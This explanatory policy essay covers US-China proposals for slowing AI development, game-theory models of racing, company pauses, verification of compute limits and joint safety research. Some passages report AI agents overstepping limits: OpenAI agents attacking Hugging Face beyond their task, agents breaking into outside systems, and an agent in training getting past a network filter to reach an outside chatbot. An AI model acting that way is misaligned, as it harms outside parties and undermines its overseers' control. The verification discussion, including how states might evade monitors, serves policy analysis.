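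The incident channel may be an example of such an idea. In an essay written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao urged the two countries to strengthen communication about major AI incidents. Four months later they agreed to set up a channel. The Americans had proposed it, so at most Xiao and her colleagues helped prepare Beijing to accept it. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a similar case for his group's meetings in Shanghai and Beijing before the same summit. His *Ahead of Beijing* describes them as quiet preparation for serious dialogue and argues that if Americans stay away, others will design the rules without them.

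Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has suggested that the unofficial groups next discuss which other strategic weapons the Lima principle should cover. He also wants the two countries to examine each step in the use of nuclear weapons, from deployment to the final decision, to find where AI is dangerous and where both could accept a limit. Retired officers and researchers could begin this work without access to secret systems, and either government could still reject the result.

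## Slowing development together: the idea, the proposals and the official answers

Scientists and campaigners have called for slower AI development since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies joined them. Some of their proposals depend on China slowing down too. Trump has rejected the idea, and Beijing has avoided a direct answer. There is no public sign that the two governments have ever negotiated a slowdown.

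### What counts as a coordinated slowdown

In a coordinated slowdown, each government accepts a limit on AI development in return for the other accepting one. For example, the United States and China could agree that for one year no company in either country would train a model with more computing power than the largest existing model required, and that either government could withdraw if the other cheated. If OpenAI alone stopped training for a year, the pause would be unilateral, and its rivals in both countries could use the time to catch up.

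A permanent ban goes further than a slowdown because it rules out a kind of AI for good instead of delaying it. Many proposals called bans fall in between, since they would end once certain conditions were met.

A cap on training compute is one way to slow AI development, but progress continues under a cap because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years under a fixed cap, a developer could build a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start.

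Governments could also agree to be ready to slow down later. They would choose a warning sign, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers without permission, and prepare to stop when it appeared. This requires little of them now, so it is the easiest version to accept, but it fails if the two sides disagree about whether the sign has appeared. China has come closer to endorsing this version than any other. Its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments, but he did not say what would count as a critical moment or who would decide to stop. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites the speech.

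### Two games

Whether a slowdown could hold depends partly on what each country would gain by breaking it. Game theorists study such choices with tables of payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each player. In the two tables here, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is China's.

| First game | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
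| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows, the United States gets 3 points by slowing and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better by one point whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both countries race and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by slowing.

| Second game | China slows | China races |
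|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the second game, slowing together is worth more than winning the race alone, so the best choice depends on what the other side will do. If China slows with probability *p*, the United States can expect 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from racing. Slowing is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* > 1/2. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt.

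Reassurance can therefore change the American decision only in the second game. If talks raised the American estimate of *p* from 40% to 60%, the United States should switch from racing to slowing in that game, but should keep racing in the first.

A belief that AI is dangerous can turn the first game into one like the second. Suppose that any race has some chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with 0. Racing against a country that slows is then worth less than 4 on average, and if the chance of catastrophe is above 25%, it is worth less than the 3 each country gets from slowing together. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is about how likely such a catastrophe is.

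### Who thinks which game describes AI

Trump talks as if the first game were the right one. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also believes the feared disasters won't happen, so he sees nothing that would make winning less valuable.

MIRI takes the opposite view. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a government that understood the danger would not want to race even if it were sure of coming first.

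Other writers have different reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is unclear why the United States should expect to stay in control of it. Even so, he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

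Amodei's view has changed. In January 2026 he published an essay on the dangers of AI, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei rejected a slowdown as a remedy, calling the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. This position roughly matches the first game. By September he thought the dangers serious enough to justify slowing, though he still expected China to race unless something changed, which is closer to the second game with a low value of *p*.

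Neither table accounts for China being behind. A slowdown that froze the two countries in their present positions would be worth less to China. If slowing together were worth only 3.5 to China in the second game, with its other payoffs unchanged, Chinese officials would need to be more than two-thirds sure of American restraint before they slowed. McGuire goes further and doubts that China would accept rules that keep it behind.

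The tables also treat the choice as if it were made only once, but the real countries choose again every month. Either could slow briefly, then speed up again if it didn't see the other slow too. They could also agree on penalties. If a country that raced while the other slowed lost two points, perhaps through new trade restrictions, its payoff in the first game would fall from 4 to 2. Slowing would then be the better choice whenever *p* was above one half, as in the second game. But the penalty works only if the other country can detect the cheating.

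### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in March. The letter didn't mention China, which had no model close to GPT-4 at the time.

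The same institute published a shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, who also attends the IDAIS meetings, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The proposal would have allowed companies to keep improving ordinary models, but the statement contained no test for when a model comes too close to superintelligence, so it could not have served as the text of an agreement.

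MIRI's researchers offered such a text in November 2025, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. They would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP. Anyone who owned more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

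These limits are very strict. The cap is about one-twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so someone who secretly used 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could build a more powerful one by adding compute. Because better methods would gradually make the cap less effective, the draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer.

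The treaty would therefore stop frontier development rather than slow it, for as long as its members thought superintelligence too dangerous to build. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is still useful because it shows how much two governments would have to accept if they took the danger as seriously as MIRI does.

### Amodei's proposal

An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", adding that progress would still seem fast.

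The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones, which could accelerate progress. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, going beyond their assigned task. Amodei thought that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

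His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its own staff's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as test the finished product. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He said this would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

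Only the last step involves a coordinated slowdown between the two countries. In the earlier steps, Amodei thinks the United States can slow only by as much as its lead over China, according to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*. To protect that lead, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote access to chips, and prevent unauthorised distillation.

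This condition limits how much time the plan could gain. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If the American lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, American companies could delay reaching any given capability by seven months, either by stopping completely for seven months or by working at half speed for 14. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months without the drafting it describes, which suggests that perfectly enforced controls might gain Amodei about a year. He would need China's agreement to gain a second year.

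But the plan offers Beijing little in exchange. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that both countries want to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokehold over them. If Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In the second game, China would also benefit from a lower risk of losing control of AI, as Amodei could reply. But Chinese officials would first have to believe that the United States would slow down too, which is harder when the plan is designed to preserve an American lead.

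In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". When it proposed pacing four months later, Chinese readers could reasonably suspect that the proposal was another attempt to ensure that democracies lead.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the call to slow frontier AI development and said his company would also admit permanent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. OhmyNews points out that Altman and Musk publicly endorsed a slower pace but not the measures against China.

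American critics questioned whether Amodei was the right person to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. A general slowdown would benefit the leading company. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits, though it doesn't make the argument for slowing down wrong.

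In November, Amodei (2026) addressed that question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for AI legislation and describing what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz's December reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages other companies to race as well. He thinks Anthropic could set the same example from second place. Beijing could make a similar objection. An American company would give better evidence of its intentions by slowing down before asking China to do so than by publishing an essay.

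### Washington's answer

The day after Amodei's first essay was published, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the country could have guardrails, but that "negative forces" were stirring up fears of things that would not happen, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. On 26 September, the day after Xi's state visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

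Trump later said, "I don't mind guardrails." In Shenzhen in November, VOA reports, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". He also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it.

These remarks conflict less than they appear to, because a guardrail limits what a model may do or sets tests it must pass, while brakes would delay the next model. Trump seems willing to consider guardrails as long as Americans write the rules, and has consistently refused brakes. Strict testing could still slow a company if its model failed, but Trump has not suggested that he wants this.

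Some members of Congress want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She did not make this conditional on China doing the same, so she was proposing a unilateral pause. Even after her party takes control of Congress, Trump could veto such a bill, and her post is not evidence that most Democrats would vote for it.

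### Beijing's answer

On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about slowing AI development, saying that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called on companies to slow frontier development and that Amodei saw a Chinese advantage as a risk to American security. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), records the full reply. Guo, the ministry's spokesperson, said that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance and serve nobody's interest.

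Guo didn't say whether AI development should slow down. His reply was partly an attack on Amodei, as many reports presented it, but its target is clearer in Chinese. Lianhe Zaobao quotes him as objecting to people who spread "threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*). The English "fear-mongering" suggests that he was dismissing the dangers of AI, but the Chinese phrase could just as well refer to the claim in the question that China is a threat.

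His answer the next day supports the second reading. Bloomberg asked him to clarify his position on a slowdown and AI's risks. He replied that AI is developing "at an incredible speed", which makes it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He also mentioned a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. Guo accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis, including the speed of development and the risk of losing control, without accepting the remedy. According to OhmyNews, he added that no single country or company could produce an effective solution and that the problem needed genuine multilateralism.

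Other parts of the Chinese state responded the same week. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "security barrier" around AI and closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and applications, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). His call for "healthy and orderly" development implies control more than delay. Xi was at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi when the essay appeared. He announced there that China would set up an open-source AI community for the group, which would spread the technology faster.

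OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects to American companies setting a limit on the pace of AI development, rather than to the limit itself. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Chinese officials have never said they would accept a limit set by someone else. China also benefits from leaving the question open, because it can appear responsible about risk while its companies catch up.

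### Chinese scholars and developers

In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two of China's most senior computer scientists, signed a statement supporting a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Both work at Tsinghua, as does Xue Lan, who advises the government on AI governance. In an interview translated by Pekingnology, Xue welcomes public worries about AI because they can help society agree on how to prevent harm. He supports caution in general there but doesn't recommend slower development.

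Scholars at Fudan University are more suspicious of American motives. They write that the debate in Washington still reflects a "binary logic" in which the United States must stay dominant and stop China from catching up. They cite Anthropic's article from May as an example, describing it as a call to slow China's AI development. They were writing mainly about chips, but an analyst who sees American policy this way would probably regard a joint slowdown as a trap.

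The two groups disagree less than it seems. Yao and Zhang signed a statement that nobody in any country should build the technology yet. The Fudan scholars object to measures that would slow only China. Equal limits on both countries might satisfy both groups, but would also preserve the American lead.

No Chinese developer seems to have answered Amodei's appeal or announced a pause. DeepSeek released a new model, V4.1 Flash, two days before his essay and cut its prices. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, did respond to the original pause letter in 2023, arguing that failing to develop the technology would be the greatest danger. The silence in 2026 is weak evidence of what Chinese companies think, since their executives have little reason to take a public position on a question Guo had avoided. Chinese models also lag behind the American ones, so their developers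 may not yet have seen the behaviour that alarmed OpenAI.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents had broken into outside systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

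OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI ended that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools, such as a web browser, until it was confident it had better safeguards. At the end of the month Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

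Both companies changed their conduct in response to what their own agents had done. This was not a coordinated slowdown, and no engagement between the United States and China caused it. The pauses were also partial. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

The pauses are still useful evidence about the games. OpenAI stopped more than once during fierce competition, which it would not have done if racing were always better for a company. Stopping was partly in its own interest, since an accident with its own agents could drive away customers and invite regulation. But a few weeks' delay does little harm to a company months ahead of its Chinese rivals. The pauses show that a frontier company can halt training quickly when it wants to, but very little about whether it would accept a year-long halt.

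### Whether the two governments have ever negotiated a slowdown

Nothing public suggests that the two governments have discussed slowing AI development together. Neither government's account of the Geneva talks or the Washington and Shenzhen summits mentions the pace of development. Trump and Xi may have talked about it privately, especially in September, when Amodei's essay was less than two weeks old. But Trump's remark about brakes a day after the visit makes it very unlikely that they seriously discussed a limit. A coordinated slowdown is below the lowest grade on the scale of results, because no official meeting on the subject is on record.

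Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. That confidence also gives Trump less reason to slow down.

The most relevant item on the official agenda is Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would not slow development by itself, but if the two governments wanted to be ready to stop at a warning sign, they would first need tests that both trusted to detect it. They could develop those tests without either accepting a limit now.

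## How a joint slowdown could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would still have a reason to cheat. Verification, or checking that the other side keeps the agreement, makes cheating less attractive. Researchers have proposed many ways to verify limits on AI development, but most of the technical methods are still prototypes. There is no public sign that either government has funded or tested them for this purpose.

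### Why checking changes the incentives

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each country gets 3 points if both slow, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races while the other slows. Suppose both have agreed to slow, but one secretly keeps racing. The other country has a probability *q* of catching it. If it does, it ends the deal and both race, so the cheating country gets 1 point. Otherwise the cheating country gets 4. Its expected payoff is therefore 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*.

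Keeping the agreement has a payoff of 3, so restraint is better when 3 > 4 − 3*q*, which means *q* > 1/3. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect. A system that caught four cheats in ten would be enough to make cheating the worse choice. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives the general rule that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

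The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, though. If a government valued winning the race in secret at 10 points, its expected payoff from cheating would be 10 − 9*q*, and its rival would have to catch it about 78% of the time to deter it. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value winning even more.

The simple model also leaves out false alarms. Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray could cause a mismatch in the records by flipping a bit in a computer's memory. If monitors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *f*, and the deal collapses each time, the expected payoff from honesty falls to 3 − 2*f*. Then *q* has to exceed (1 + 2*f*)/3, which is 40% if *f* is 10%.

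The model also treats cheating exposed after a year the same as cheating exposed in the first week, but a country caught after a year may have a finished AI system that it can keep using. The honest country, meanwhile, gets nothing for as long as the cheating goes unnoticed, so it may refuse to sign unless *q* is far above the level that would deter its rival.

### How big a forbidden training run would be

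Most verification proposals focus on chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explains that chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A developer would therefore need about 32,000 H100s to finish a banned run in that time.

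According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 such chips need about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. The forbidden run would then draw about 32 MW day and night, as much as about 27,000 American homes. That would be hard to miss in a small town but would stand out less among data centres, since an estimate they cite puts the number above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. A developer could also make the run less conspicuous by spreading it over a year, which would take only about a quarter as many chips and a quarter of the power.

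### Finding the chips

A chip register would track every advanced AI chip from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors would also need access to China's own chip factories, which Beijing is building up to escape foreign control.

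Existing chips are harder to register than new ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the others, but about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. The run in the example needs only one chip in every 630, so a register could not rule it out until almost every chip was registered.

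Owners can also move chips after registering them. Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server can show roughly how far away it could be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive. The paper also describes a cruder check, in which the authorities ask a buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip. Both checks can show that a chip is where it should be, but not what it has been computing.

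Each government can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres without the other's permission. The main clue is the cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the smaller ones. It should easily recognise a 32 MW site if the owner made no effort to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out that a determined state has hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, a range that includes the run in the example.

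Electricity records could help identify data centres, which draw power steadily, whereas most offices use much less at night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion. The records are therefore more useful for confirming an existing suspicion than for raising a new one.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

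Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can visit it, count its chips, and install cameras and seals. They can confirm that a hall is switched off, but if it is running, they can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, describes three technical ways to answer that question. In the first, security features inside the chips record what the chips have run. This gives the most complete picture, but older chips may need replacing, and each side would have to trust hardware that its rival might have tampered with.

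Another option is to attach a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so this traffic can show whether they did the work the developer declared. Owners could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips.

Monitors could also estimate how much computing a site has done from its power use. If the developer's declared work accounts for only 70% of that total, the developer would have to explain the other 30%. To prevent false declarations, inspectors would use the declared code and data to rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on computers they trust, then compare the results.

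The remaining three layers of Baker and colleagues' proposed scheme rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. People can reveal things that no sensor would notice, such as a secret site or an order to falsify records. It is very uncertain how often they would do so, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prosecution for espionage, and an American working on a classified project would face similar charges. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but a government determined to cheat would have a strong incentive to undermine those protections.

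Combining layers of verification helps even when each is weak. Two independent methods that each had a 20% chance of catching a violation would together have a 36% chance, enough to deter cheating in the simple game. But Baker and colleagues warn that a country that cheats will choose the weakest point. Monitoring every declared data centre well would achieve little if a country could easily build a secret one, so the layers also have to cover hidden sites.

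### Why a limit on training compute weakens

Better algorithms would make the limit in the example less effective. If they kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer could get the same result two years later with about 4,000 chips instead of 32,000. The governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to find smaller sites and monitor more companies. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would work for longer, because both deal with individual chips.

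Distributed training causes a similar problem. A developer who can split a training run among several data centres doesn't need one large site, and smaller sites are harder to spot. Splitting a run has usually made it less efficient, because the chips must exchange so much data, but engineers keep reducing that loss. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss will become very small, so their proposals cover small data centres as well as large ones.

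A third weakness is that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into producing answers for the model to learn from, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart to enforce the limit on further training in MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Developers can also improve a finished model's answers without any training, by letting it think longer about each question.

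For this reason Cankaya considers totals of training compute too coarse to reveal covert development. He wants monitors to keep evidence that identifies every run of a model, including each one that produces a piece of text. Auditors could then check almost any rule the two governments might agree on, including which models a company may use and for what. But the monitors would have to record nearly everything a company does.

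Governments could instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might check such a restriction, and acknowledges that work on the subject could also help evaders. This kind of restriction is likely to be harder to verify, because a few people with a modest number of chips can develop an idea that later makes a large training run unnecessary.

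### Inspection and secrecy

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

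AI inspections would face the same difficulty, but more severely. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has stolen the whole product. American companies that already complain of distillation would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors near the weights. China has a different secret to protect, because a complete register of its chips would show Washington which ones were smuggled, and American officials could use it to tighten export controls. Both countries also use AI chips for military and intelligence work.

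Cankaya proposes a way to check a data centre without its secrets leaving the site. Network taps would record the work, and the owner would keep the records. The foreign monitors would receive only a hash of each record, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The monitors would then pick records at random. The owner would feed these into a sealed computing room on the site, which would repeat the work and report only whether the work complied with the rules.

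Random checks can deter cheating even if auditors examine very little. If they repeat 1% of the recorded jobs, a country that has disguised a forbidden run as 41 false entries has about a 34% chance of being caught, just above the one-third needed to deter cheating in the simple game. With 500 false entries, the chance is more than 99%. These figures assume that the taps record everything and that repeating a job always exposes a false entry, which nobody has yet shown against a hostile state.

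The two sides would also need to trust the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that the backdoors existed. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) cites the episode as a reason for Chinese scepticism about Western verification tools. Cankaya would have simple devices from different suppliers make the same calculation and then compare the results, so that neither country has to rely on the other's chips. Harack and colleagues suggest building a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, to run the confidential checks on hardware that both sides have inspected.

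These designs address much of the objection for commercial secrets but are less convincing for military ones, because even the size and timing of a country's computing could reveal its plans. War on the Rocks adds that better AI would help inspectors draw more conclusions from the same records, so data that seemed harmless when the two countries signed could become sensitive later. An agreement to declare large training runs in advance would be less restrictive than a limit, since both countries could continue developing AI. But monitors would still have to find undeclared runs, so the conflict over secrecy would remain.

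### What exists today

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and spying | In use, and neither needs the other country's consent |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Could start with little preparation, but effectiveness unknown |
| Video inspection of data centres | Relatively established for export controls |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Possible with existing technology, but new to export enforcement |
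| Network taps and repeated workloads | Small prototypes |
| Records made inside chips | Basic security features exist, but not a version that rivals could trust |

Prototype verification systems are far smaller than the data centres they would have to monitor. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and repeated workloads on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that a government-funded institute attacks the system using a plan Lucid doesn't see in advance, and that the institute will publish failures as well as successes. Both companies have an interest in promoting the verification technology they develop, so the independent attacks will be better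 evidence than the companies' own descriptions.

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would be useful progress, but in a very large data centre a 10% error could hide as much computing as the whole run in the example. Power measurements would therefore need support from another method.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then. Cankaya's goal is a system that governments could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. Nobody has built such a system at full scale, so this goal doesn't contradict the five-year estimate. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around most of the technical layers of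 verification until researchers solve several open problems.

Five years is a long time if, as Amodei feared in September 2026, serious damage could come within six to 12 months. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that if the two governments wanted a pause now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Its author is not an expert, but the technical papers support the point. Inspectors can check that a building has no power much more easily than they can check what thousands of working chips are computing. A shutdown is far more expensive, though, because the same chips serve paying customers. Better tools would mainly make a slowdown cheaper by letting the data centres keep running under supervision.

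Much of the pressure to develop those tools has come from outside government. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the main AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues also urged Washington to speed up work on verification technology, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure slowing AI would be worthwhile, but want the option available. Free Times reports, without citing a named official, that the US government considers the tools too immature to support a treaty. If it does, that is a reason to fund testing.

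Researchers from both countries agree that testing is the next step. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) called for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry. Lu Chuanying of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a co-author.

Governments' closest experience with this kind of checking comes from enforcing American export controls, which already requires some companies to report where their chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using these controls to try out methods that a later agreement could adopt. Engineers would learn whether the devices work. But China resents the controls and would know the devices as tools for enforcing them, which could make it less willing to accept the same equipment under an agreement it joined.

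## Joint safety research: what has been done and what could be shared

American and Chinese researchers have co-written tens of thousands of AI papers, some about safety. Their governments have never announced a joint test of an AI model, and the science agreement they renewed in December 2024 does not cover AI.

Joint work on AI safety takes three main forms. Researchers write papers together, government institutes test a model together, and experts from many countries agree on a consensus document. Each country also studies the other's models on its own, which can make AI safer but isn't joint research.

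### Co-authored papers

The most recent count of collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. WIRED used OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming tool, to analyse 5,290 papers from the 2025 conference. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports that 141 of them (2.7%) involved such collaboration, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. A difference that small could easily be chance, so joint work at the conference seems to have held steady.

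Those papers cover every kind of AI research. The best evidence on safety research alone comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. China kept first place in the later years counted, but the count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the trend since the release of ChatGPT is unknown.

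American and Chinese researchers have probably written few AI safety papers together. They wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Georgetown University researchers estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers are about safety. If the same share applied to the joint papers, about 900 would be about safety, or 90 a year.

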